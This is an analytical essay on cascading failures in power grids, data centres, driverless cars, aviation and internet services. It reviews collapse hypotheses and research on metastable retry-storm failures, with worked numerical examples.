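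The first scheme, which belonged to the grid, used automatic switches that disconnect a faulty power line and then reconnect it, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. Here the fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. The switches reconnected the line three times from each end, and two of these attempts coincided, so there were six faults including the original. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal.

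The second scheme was in the data centres. When the voltage dips, their batteries take over and normally return the load to the grid moments later. But many data centres also count the dips, and after three within a minute they switch to their own generators until a person reconnects them to the grid. This protects the equipment from a grid that seems unstable.

The voltage dips came at roughly 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid at once and stayed off for hours. If the grid's switches had been set to wait more than a minute between successive pairs of attempts to restore power, no data centre would have counted three dips in a minute, but customers would have waited longer for power after ordinary faults.

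Everything except the lightning protector worked as designed. Dulac and colleagues described this kind of accident, in which sound components interact badly. It was also an unusual common-mode failure, because the data centres had separate owners who had chosen similar settings. With so much demand gone, the grid had too much power, and voltage and frequency rose. Neither reached a dangerous level, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it.

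The problem has since grown. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, reported that data centres drawing another 1,500 megawatts disconnected in February 2025, and that data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts did so on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, the first disconnections raised the voltage so much that a second group of data centres disconnected in response, much as power plants had done in Spain the year before. The loss was nearly 4% of the demand on PJM's whole system, and PJM restored the balance within nine minutes.

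Engineers had understood the main mechanism since NERC's review in January 2025, but a larger event occurred 18 months later. In July 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to write binding rules for data centres. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through a voltage dip until 2027.

### Driverless cars wait for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

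Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks for remote confirmation before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked during smaller power failures. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day and sent a burst of requests that created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

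A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose a team can answer ten requests a minute. At eight a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At fifteen, the queue grows by five every minute, and a car that joins after 20 minutes waits ten minutes. One team can usually serve a large fleet because cars run into difficulty at different times, but in a city-wide power failure every car needs help at once for the same reason.

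Waymo later paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. It has begun giving the cars information about power failures so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the checks that Waymo once thought necessary. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a news report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

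Waymo's account is weaker evidence than the official reviews of the other failures. The company has an interest in how the public sees the event, and its account leaves out how many cars stalled, how long they were stalled, and how many requests went unanswered. Waymo also blames the gridlock mostly on the dark signals.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Forty years before NATS's computers stopped, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the position such failures put people in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she considered industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over most of the work. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable, but they automate only the tasks they understand well enough to program. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks.

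Automation also takes away the practice operators need to deal with conditions the system cannot handle. Manual skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched a process for months has a poor sense of its current state and needs time to understand it before acting sensibly. Watching is also difficult, because even motivated people cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A good control system may also compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can, so the operator learns of the problem late. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest spending on training.

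Her argument fits much of what happened in these cases. NATS's data-entry staff normally corrected the few flight plans that the computers rejected, and had seven terminals for the purpose. On 28 August they had to do the computers' work themselves. In the Flash Crash, some trading firms went back to manual trading when volumes were nearly ten times normal, and could keep up with only some of their shares. Requests for help from Waymo's cars peaked when help was scarcest. The case of Virginia's data centres fits less well, because they disconnected from the grid too quickly for even a well-trained operator to intervene.

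An experiment with airline pilots partly supports Bainbridge's claim about fading skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study had only 16 pilots and no measurements from earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost to automation.

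### What airline accidents show about automation

These failures are a biased sample because, as Perrow pointed out, nobody investigates the days when nothing goes wrong. Even in the Flash Crash, more than 98% of shares traded within 10% of their earlier price. A fairer test compares the rate of failure before and after automation.

Airlines have some of the best records for this purpose. Over the past half century, they gave more and more of the work of flying to autopilots, flight computers and automatic warning systems. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated the worldwide risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight would die in an accident or attack:

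| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

By this measure, flying became about 39 times safer. Several serious crashes since then, including one in India in June 2025 that killed 260 people, do not come close to offsetting that improvement.

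As automation spread, engines also became more reliable, weather forecasts and radar improved, and airlines trained crews to work together and question the captain. Comparing types of aircraft isolates the effect of automation somewhat better. Airbus's accident statistics show roughly 3 fatal accidents per million flights for the earliest jets and about 0.1 for the most automated generation, in which computers prevent the pilot from making certain dangerous manoeuvres. But newer aircraft also have better engines and structures, and Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells the most automated kind.

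The airline record also includes accidents of the sort Bainbridge warned about. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing, held its nose too high and lost control, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Automation contributed to these accidents, but it appears from the overall figures to have prevented more deaths than it caused.

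Aviation has advantages that many internet services lack. Manufacturers change certified aircraft slowly, and pilots rehearse rare failures in simulators. Official investigators examine every major crash, and regulators can force the whole industry to act on what they find. Airbus also runs its flight controls on several computers with different hardware and software, so one programming error is unlikely to stop them all. The airline record is therefore evidence that people can automate a dangerous activity safely, but not that automation is safe everywhere.

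The death rate also measures a different kind of risk from the NATS failure. Most crashes involve one aircraft, and one crash does not usually make another more likely, so a falling death rate is weak evidence about failures that strike many places at once. The NATS failure killed nobody and does not appear in the table. Shared software can connect crashes too. Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, the same program reacted to false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Every aircraft of that model carried the program, and regulators around the world grounded all of them, nearly 400 in total.

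## 2013 to 2023: from outages to the claim of civilisational collapse

Between 2013 and 2023, several researchers worried about systems that nobody can switch off or replace. Some argued that a failure in such systems could spread until it brought down a civilisation. By contrast, regulators could ground every Boeing 737 MAX because airlines had other aircraft to fly.

### The time bomb and the weeds

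In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), Dirk Helbing argued that tightly connected systems can fail without any outside shock. In a crowd above a certain density, for example, small accidental pushes pass from body to body and add up until people fall and suffocate, though nobody meant any harm. Helbing thought that larger systems, thinner reserves, denser connections and rapid innovation were pushing the world's networks towards similar thresholds, and he asked whether people had unintentionally built a "global time bomb".

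Helbing also simulated how a cascade can become hard to reverse, using an epidemic on a grid of 2,500 nodes. Each healthy node earns one unit of money per step, and each recovery costs 80. A fully healthy grid can pay for about 31 recoveries per step, but a grid with half its nodes infected can pay for only about 16. Infection reduces the income that pays for recovery, so once the budget runs out, the infection spreads explosively. Helbing chose the cost of 80 for the simulation and did not measure it in any real network, so the model shows how damage could last but does not estimate how likely that is.

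The World Economic Forum's 2018 report on global risks applied this kind of thinking to AI in a scenario about "AI weeds", simple programs that multiply until they choke the internet. Oliver Wyman's *A Tangled Web* (2018) reprints the scenario with a warning that it is not a prediction. Joelle Jenny, the former diplomat who contributed the scenario, explained the steps in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*. Companies build programs to tidy up computers and speed up the flow of data. To make them more useful, engineers let them hide from antivirus software, copy themselves, move between machines and change their own code. Because the copies vary and compete for space, they evolve, and the ones that spread best fill up memory and bandwidth without anyone intending it.

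Something similar happened on a small scale in 1988, when a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program that slowed thousands of computers, apparently without meaning to damage them. Administrators removed it within days. Evolving programs would be harder to remove, but the scenario includes no reason why engineers would give them all four abilities and then fail to contain them. Jenny herself wrote that the weeds would not end the world.

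### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim made a much more detailed case for collapse. He started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are helpful technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim suggested that a civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball, because helpful technologies accumulate and come to depend on one another. He hypothesised that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

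His example is a farm. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow what it lacked from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a maize farmer may not know which fields to water, and a dairy farmer may not be able to look up how much feed to order. Going back is hard because farmers have scrapped the old equipment and the people who knew the old methods have retired.

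The simplest version of the argument is a system that needs every one of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ in some period, and the parts fail independently, the system's probability of failure is

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

where ∏ means that the terms for all the parts are multiplied together. The product is the chance that everything works. With three parts that each fail with probability 0.001, the system fails about 0.3% of the time. With 1,000 such parts, the chance that everything works is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%, so the system fails with a probability of about 63%.

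If every part has an equally reliable backup that fails independently, the chance that a part and its backup both fail is one in a million, and the risk for the whole system falls to about 0.1%. But if one failure in ten disables both together, as happened when NATS's two computers ran the same software on the same flight plan, the risk rises to about 10%. If one failure in a hundred is shared, the risk is about 1%. Adding a third copy would barely help if the shared failures disabled all three.

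Manheim wrote that several large failures are vanishingly unlikely to coincide if they are independent, so complete collapse requires failures to become more correlated or larger. As evidence of hidden connections, he described how car makers bought metallic paint from several suppliers. In 2011 they discovered that all of these suppliers bought pigment from one factory, which the Japanese tsunami had shut down. Research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12–13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same second-level suppliers.

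The paint example also shows a limit of the formula, which applies only to parts the system can't do without. People often find substitutes once they have to. Some car makers stopped taking orders for certain colours but kept selling cars in others.

It also leaves out repair. Suppose the period is a year and it takes a day to replace a failed part. The system with 1,000 parts and no backups then breaks down about once a year, for about a day each time. This would be a nuisance, and could be deadly for a hospital, but it wouldn't be a collapse.

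Because the hypothesis includes the word "indefinitely", how the risk changes over time matters too. The same formula works for years instead of parts, so a constant 0.1% annual risk of collapse adds up to 63% over 1,000 years, even if nothing becomes more complex. But if the annual risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the chance of ever collapsing stays below 10%. To show that collapse is nearly certain, Manheim therefore has to show why the risk wouldn't fall fast enough to prevent it.

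### Would fragility keep growing?

Manheim named three assumptions and accepted that his hypothesis would fail if any of them were false.

Manheim assumed that new technology will continue to favour efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport. This is a modest requirement, but efficiency and resilience don't always conflict. He said that fault-tolerant computing, which spreads work over many machines, arguably improves both. Jacobson's repair of TCP also improved both, because it prevented congestion collapse and let senders use the whole link.

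He also assumed that resources will stay scarce. If a society became rich enough, it could build spare capacity everywhere. But wealth might not be enough, because companies could use the extra resources to compete harder.

Finally, Manheim assumed that fragility will remain hard to see. If engineers could find weak points easily, they could add backups where they were needed. He noted that mathematical proofs about software might help with this, and AI systems have since begun to write such proofs. But engineers also have to fix the weaknesses they find. They understood why Virginia's data centres had disconnected together in 2024, yet a larger group of data centres did the same in 2026.

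Manheim explains such delays in economic terms. A company can lose only what it has, but its failure may cost others much more, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for society. NATS's choice about extra staff fits this argument, because the organisations that received most of the savings were not the ones that bore most of the losses.

Manheim's most important concession in the paper is that modern computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to cope with broken parts. He compared them with ecosystems, where many different species can do the same job. Computer systems usually rely on identical copies, and companies keep only as many as their planned level of reliability requires. He therefore expected networks to survive the faults that engineers had anticipated and to be vulnerable to the rest. This is plausible, and it resembles Carlson and Doyle's forest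 model, but it makes the internet a poor example of fragility growing by default. To show that the internet is becoming more fragile, someone would need evidence that the danger from unanticipated faults is growing faster than engineers are learning about them.

Manheim argued that growing fragility would lead to collapse only if people could not return to simpler systems, failures were rare enough for systems to grow until no one could replace them, and the failures spread or shared a cause. He added that moderate spending on safety could make things worse, because a system that seldom fails has more time to become complex before its weaknesses are discovered.

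This last argument makes the hypothesis hard to test, because its supporters can explain a long period without failures as complexity building up unnoticed and cite frequent failures as direct evidence of fragility. It also leaves out that engineers can cause small failures on purpose. A company that regularly switches off one of its own data centres learns about its weaknesses without waiting for an accident.

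### Perrow's theory applied to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) applied Perrow's grid to AI. They concluded that AI systems were already complex and would become tightly coupled as companies connected them to one another, making an accident of Perrow's kind "only a matter of time". Their claim is much more limited than Manheim's, because they did not expect AI to cause mass deaths soon.

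They added two properties to Perrow's. One is availability, since almost anyone can get an AI model but very few people can build a reactor. The other is incompleteness, meaning developers release AI systems that work only part of the time and may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Their best argument for complexity is that a neural network that translates text leaves engineers no intermediate results to check. Older translation programs worked in stages, such as labelling the parts of speech and then choosing words, and engineers could check the result of each stage. A neural network translates in one go. The operators at Three Mile Island were in a similar position, because they had to infer the state of the core from indirect readings.

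Other parts of the essay are weaker. Bianchi and colleagues cited the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, as a sign of complexity. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their number measures its size rather than complexity in Perrow's sense. Bianchi and colleagues also conceded that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed the output of one model into another. On Perrow's theory, the AI of the time therefore lacked one of the two properties that are dangerous in combination.

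Their examples don't fit the theory well either. A translation program turned "good morning" into "attack them", and an innocent man got into trouble with the police. An automated system in India refused food rations to someone who later starved. These are serious harms, but as Bianchi and colleagues describe them, each began with one wrong output, so they look more like component failures. The essay also treats Chernobyl as a confirmation of Perrow's theory, though Perrow did not count it as a system accident. The essay gives no rate for "a matter of time", so no number of accident-free years could contradict the claim.

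Bianchi and colleagues suggested loosening the coupling by having AI systems ask a person for confirmation before they act. This should help when requests arrive one at a time. Waymo's cars had a similar safeguard, which produced a backlog of requests when thousands of traffic signals went dark in San Francisco in 2025.

### Facebook loses its tools

A failure becomes much harder to end if it disables the means of repair. Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is a well-documented example. The company's backbone, as Facebook (2021) described it, is a private network of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable that links its data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* gives the sequence of events:

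1. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the backbone's spare capacity. It disconnected every data centre instead. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.
2. Smaller Facebook sites ran the company's name servers, which turn names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Each site was programmed to stop advertising its location to the internet if it could not reach the data centres, because that normally meant its own connection was bad.
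3. All the sites lost contact at once, so all of them withdrew. The name servers still worked, but no one could find them.
4. Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages had also stopped working.

Facebook said that its separate network for reaching equipment in emergencies was down as well, so it sent engineers to the data centres. They lost more time getting access because the company had made both the buildings and the machines hard to tamper with. The outage lasted about seven hours. Facebook's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, still thought that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

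Experts who spoke to Communications of the ACM did not consider the bug in the auditing program the main contributor to the outage. An engineer who knew that one command could disconnect the whole backbone would certainly have predicted an outage, but would have found it harder to predict that the name servers would withdraw together, or that the repair tools and emergency network would fail too. Complexity therefore explains the length of the outage better than it explains how the outage began.

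Restarting was risky. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and the sudden return of all users could have overloaded electrical equipment and crashed the software again. Facebook brought services back gradually, using experience from drills in which it took whole data centres offline, though it had never rehearsed the loss of the entire backbone. Facebook's *More details on today's outage* (2010) describes an earlier difficult restart, in which engineers had to turn off the whole site to let overloaded databases recover and then readmitted users slowly.

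The rest of the internet stayed up during the 2021 outage, but it was affected. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, told Krebs on Security (2021) that stray requests for addresses rose by 40% worldwide.

Circular dependencies like Facebook's are easy to create by accident. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes another at Meta, Facebook's parent company. A scheduler, which starts and stops other programs, relied on a data store that it also managed. A faulty update made the scheduler stop programs it should have left running, including the data store, and this stopped the scheduler too. Engineers could not undo the update in the normal way because that also required the scheduler.

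The damage was small this time because Meta had installed the update in stages, so it affected only one data centre, and engineers redirected users to others. They then restarted the scheduler with tools built to work without it. Lopreiato and colleagues wrote that the incident would have been substantially worse if Meta had not built and tested them beforehand. Engineers now practise using these tools in compulsory drills.

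### Power and telecoms need each other

Facebook's engineers could still use roads, telephones and the public electricity supply. They would have fewer resources to work with if a failure disabled both power and telecoms. Buldyrev and colleagues had modelled linked power and telecoms networks without any reserves. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 tested real networks that had batteries and generators.

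Mobile networks failed gradually. According to data from the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, small sites with little backup power went down within 30 minutes, and after two hours about 12% of the worst-affected operator's users had no service. More sites failed through the afternoon and evening as their batteries ran out. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* reports that the Portuguese operator MEO, which had invested heavily in batteries, kept much of its network running, while another operator left over 90% of its subscribers without service for more than 24 hours, longer than the blackout itself.

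The core of the internet was less affected. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at four exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, fell by between 33% and 70% within minutes but never stopped. It fell mostly because people at home had lost power. Hours later, diesel generators began to fail at one large data centre, which disrupted routing around the world more than the loss of power across two countries had. Backup power prevented the kind of abrupt joint collapse that occurs in Buldyrev's model, but concentrating equipment in one building created a different weakness.

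Restarting a grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers use the few that can start without it to power small areas called islands. They then connect the islands, keeping supply and demand in balance at every step. Some of the first attempts in Spain failed, according to Power Peak Digest, but eight islands were running three hours after the collapse. pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* gives full restoration times of about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95% of demand by seven the next morning.

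Mutual dependence puts a time limit on such a restart, because engineers in different places have to coordinate and their communications must last at least as long as the repair. If batteries last eight hours and the restart takes 16, the second half goes more slowly, which drains more batteries. The head of the European expert panel called the recovery quite rapid but recommended more restart tests and telecoms that can run for at least 24 hours, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Running for 24 hours would have left a margin of eight hours in Spain.

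Spain and Portugal could also get help from neighbouring grids with the restart. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says that the rest of the European system experienced no significant disturbance. Without outside help, Spain would have had to rely on its own electrical islands, with less time to spare.

### What has never been observed

An outage would become a lasting collapse only if it disabled the means of repair, affected everyone who could help from outside, and outlasted reserves of fuel, batteries, food and skilled staff. Facebook's outage partly met the first condition and neither of the others. The Iberian blackout drained some batteries but did not affect those who could help from outside.

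No observed failure has taken the whole internet offline. No large computer network, telephone network or power grid has permanently collapsed through its own complexity, and no society has collapsed because its networks failed. The longest outages have involved physical destruction. After Hurricane Maria wrecked much of Puerto Rico's power grid in 2017, restoring power to nearly all customers took about 11 months, even though crews and equipment could come from elsewhere.

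This record is stronger evidence against common failures than against very rare ones. If the chance of a lasting collapse were 1% a year, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in 40 years. The annual risk would have to be above about 7% for the chance of 40 years without a collapse to fall below 5%. The calculation also gives all 40 years equal weight, although for much of that time people could still bank, shop and farm without the internet.

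## 2021 to 2026: why some overloads outlast their cause

Many networks have stayed down for hours after engineers removed whatever had overloaded them. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers worked out how this happens, and for some simple systems they can now predict it.

### The trigger and the loop

Engineers used to call such outages retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) brought them into one framework, using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. A trigger, such as a surge of traffic or a loss of servers, overloads a system that was working well. The overload starts a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

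*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that handles 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000 a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, and most time out. In a common design, an answer enters the cache only after the database has returned it in time, so the timeouts also keep the cache empty. The service therefore stays down, even though the cache may be ready for use again within seconds.

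At 3,000 requests a second, this service is in what Bronson and colleagues call a vulnerable state. It normally runs well, but a large enough trigger can push it into a failure that it can't recover from by itself. Below 300 requests a second it would be stable, because the database could handle every request while the cache refilled. Operators accept the vulnerable state because it lets the same database support ten times as many requests. Carlson and Doyle's forester made a similar trade-off by planting trees where firebreaks might have gone. Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, argues that avoiding the vulnerable state isn't a general solution because some systems can't avoid it.

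The idea is older than its name, since the congestion collapse of 1986 fits the definition. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), thought the paper overstated the idea's novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. The paper also gave no figures to support its claim that these failures were common.

### Twenty-two failures

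The next year, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for temporary triggers, loops that multiplied the work, and repairs such as turning users away. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from Twitter, where some of the team worked. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations. At AWS, the largest cloud company, metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade.

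Retries kept the overload going in more than half of the public cases. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty settings or buggy code, made up about 45% of the triggers, and load surges appeared in about 35% of the incidents. Nearly half the cases had more than one trigger. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. In more than half the cases, engineers had to cut the load to recover.

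Huang and colleagues relied on companies' own accounts, which often left out details, and they marked several cases as only plausible. They found a couple of dozen cases among hundreds of reports, which suggests that most incidents are of other kinds, although metastable failures matter more among the worst ones. The survey supports the claim that large outages happen without attackers, but it doesn't compare rates over time, so it isn't evidence that such outages become more common as systems grow more complex.

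The Twitter case shows that a loop can form without retries. During a load test on a busy day, requests began to queue in a service that engineers had tuned and stress-tested for years. The longer queue took up memory, so the software spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory no longer in use. This slowed the requests and lengthened the queue further. Operators cut the load twice, but the success rate kept falling even after traffic returned to its pre-test level, so they had to restart the service.

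Some repairs made matters worse. In 2014, the storage servers of SimpleDB, an AWS database, overloaded a service they used to confirm that they were still part of the system. After several failed retries they left the system, which hampered the recovery. The engineers decided that servers should keep trying instead, which removes one limit on the load that retries can create. About a year later, storage servers in another AWS database, DynamoDB, kept retrying during a similar failure and helped prolong it. After an outage in 2013, Spotify's engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to find the cause. In the next outage, the logging added to the work of handling each failed request.

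These cases support Cook's argument that remedies can add latent defects, though they can't show how often this happens. The Spotify engineers had a sensible aim, but they didn't know that their new code would run mostly when the system had the least spare capacity.

### A retry storm, worked by hand

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) studies a system with a single server. The server can handle 10 requests a second on average, and clients send 9.5. A client that has no answer after 9 seconds sends the request again, up to three times. The earlier copy stays in the queue, so the server still works on it after the client has given up on it.

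In their simulation, requests jump to 20 a second for 200 seconds. The server falls behind by about 10 requests a second, so its 100-request queue fills in about ten seconds. Requests then return to 9.5 a second, a rate the server could handle before the jump. But 600 seconds later the queue is still full, and the server is doing almost no useful work.

The reason is the waiting time. A request with 50 others ahead of it waits about 5 seconds. With 100 ahead, it waits about 10 seconds, so the answer arrives a second too late and the client has already sent another copy. Because service times vary, the share of requests that time out rises gradually as the queue grows. By the model's formula, it is about 6% when the queue holds 75 requests, about half at 90, and about 87% at 100.

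Even a modest number of retries can keep the queue full. The model allows at most 20 requests to be waiting for another attempt. With three retries allowed, it treats three-quarters of the expired waits as leading to another attempt and the rest as clients giving up. The retry rate is therefore at most

¾ × 20 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.7 a second

Adding this to the new requests gives a rough account of the server's behaviour:

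| Situation | New requests per second | Retries per second | Total arriving | Server can handle | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load, short queue | 9.5 | Almost none | 9.5 | 10 | Stays short |
| Normal load, full queue | 9.5 | 1.7 | 11.2 | 10 | Stays full |
| Throttled load, full queue | 8 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 10 | Starts to drain |

The top two rows have the same demand and capacity and differ only in queue length. Throttling, or limiting the requests that the server accepts, shortens the queue by bringing the total just below 10. More answers then arrive in time and retries gradually stop, so the queue shrinks faster. Operators temporarily refuse about one new request in six, but can then readmit everyone. Alvaro and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that the server recovers quickly at 8 requests a second.

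A plain queue without retries can't get stuck in this way. If 9.5 requests arrive each second and the server handles 10, the queue shrinks by 0.5 a second on average, whether it holds 10 requests or 1,000. A backlog of 100 clears in about 200 seconds. If more than 10 arrive each second, the queue grows, whatever its length. Retries make the arrival rate depend on the length of the queue, so with the same settings the queue tends to stay short if it starts short and full if it starts full. Alvaro and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why mathematicians who study queues had paid so little attention to the problem.

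Alvaro and colleagues proved that a full queue in their model always drains eventually, because chance will at some point produce a long enough run of few arrivals and quick answers. But this can take a very long time. In another of their examples, based on an industrial service, one server passes 0.5 requests a second to another that can handle 2.8. Clients of the first server may retry five times, and six copies of every request would come to 3 a second, more than the second server can handle. The model takes about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour. Alvaro and colleagues use this settling time as a rough guide to whether the system can get stuck.

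No company would wait four months, because its engineers can throttle the traffic or restart the servers. A metastable failure is therefore far from a lasting collapse as long as someone can still reach the controls. It would be more dangerous if combined with a failure like Facebook's in 2021, which disabled the engineers' own tools.

### How much spare capacity is enough?

Huang and colleagues reproduced a retry storm on a real database, MongoDB, running as three copies on rented servers. A client program sent about 6,200 successful requests a second, waited up to 3 seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly took away most of the main copy's processor time.

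| Processor time removed | Duration | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | Normal | Stayed down |
| 80% | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | About 30% lower | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. The database still hadn't recovered when the test ended, several minutes after its full processing power was restored. The exact boundary between recovery and failure is uncertain because Huang and colleagues present only one run for each setting. But if a second or two can decide the outcome, a service may survive the same kind of trigger many times before one brings it down, so its past survival is weak evidence that it is safe.

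The last run shows the value of spare capacity, which Bush and Meyer had defended twenty years earlier. Huang and colleagues also worked out how much spare capacity guarantees recovery. If retries can multiply the load by at most w, a system with capacity C will always recover once the trigger has gone, provided that its normal load is below

C ÷ w

If the loop also reduces capacity, as garbage collection did at Twitter, C must also be divided by the factor by which capacity falls. If clients may retry twice, each request is sent at most three times, so a service that can handle 300 requests a second is safe below 100 new requests a second, but no load is safe if clients may retry without limit.

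With three retries, this guarantee limits Alvaro's server to 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, new requests a second, which would leave three-quarters of its capacity idle. With their other settings unchanged, Alvaro and colleagues found metastable behaviour only when arrivals were between about 9 and 10.5 a second. A company that trusts their model can therefore accept a much higher load, but it is also relying on details such as the model's limit of 20 requests waiting for another attempt. Without that limit, 8 new requests a second could bring up to 24 retries, and throttling to 8 might not be enough.

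Adding servers automatically when load rises would also help, but Huang and colleagues doubt that it is always fast or cheap enough. If a service's cache normally handles 99% of requests and then fails, the database receives 100 times its usual load.

### Sound parts that upset one another

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for describing the symptoms of such failures, above all overload, rather than the cause. In their account, a system can fail this way even when its parts work properly. Each part corrects itself after a shock, but its corrections can disturb another part. If the disturbances form a loop, which they call a metastable fault, each part can keep upsetting the next. The fault becomes a failure when the system handles work in an order that favours the disturbances over the corrections.

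Their main example is again a retry storm. A server can handle 35 requests in each time step, and 30 new ones arrive. Software on the clients' side resends every unanswered request every 4 steps, so P unanswered requests produce about P/4 retries a step. The server has room for only 5 more, and it runs out of room when

P > (35 − 30) × 4 = 20

For example, 40 unanswered requests produce 10 retries a step. Including those retries, 40 requests arrive each step and the queue grows by 5.

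The client and the server both follow reasonable rules. Resending protects the client against lost messages, and working through the queue in order reduces the server's backlog. But the retries lengthen the queue, and the server then spends much of its time answering duplicates of requests it has already answered. Those answers don't shorten the client's list, so the retries continue.

Engineers usually respond by turning users away. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to give the server two queues and have it handle new requests before retries. If a surge has left 200 requests unanswered, a single queue lets them add 50 retries to the 30 new requests in each step, so 80 arrive at a server that can handle 35. With two queues, the retries can't delay the original requests, which form an ordinary queue that cannot get stuck. In each step 30 arrive and the server handles 35, so the backlog of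 200 clears in 40 steps. By then the clients have their answers and stop retrying.

This fix works without adding servers or turning users away, but the server must be able to tell a retry from a new request. A client that labelled its retries as new would get faster service and slow everyone else's, much like the sender in Floyd's simulation that ignored lost packets.

Exponential backoff, an older remedy, doubles a client's waiting time after every failed attempt. TCP has used it since Jacobson and Karels' repairs. When 200 clients each retry every 4 steps, they send 50 retries a step. Once they wait 64 steps, they send about 3, which fits within the server's spare capacity of 5. But a client whose request really was lost may also wait 64 steps before trying again, so Farahbakhsh and colleagues favour the two queues. They add that limiting the number of retries doesn't remove the problem.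 By Huang's formula, a limit does raise the load below which recovery is certain, but most companies run their servers well above that load.

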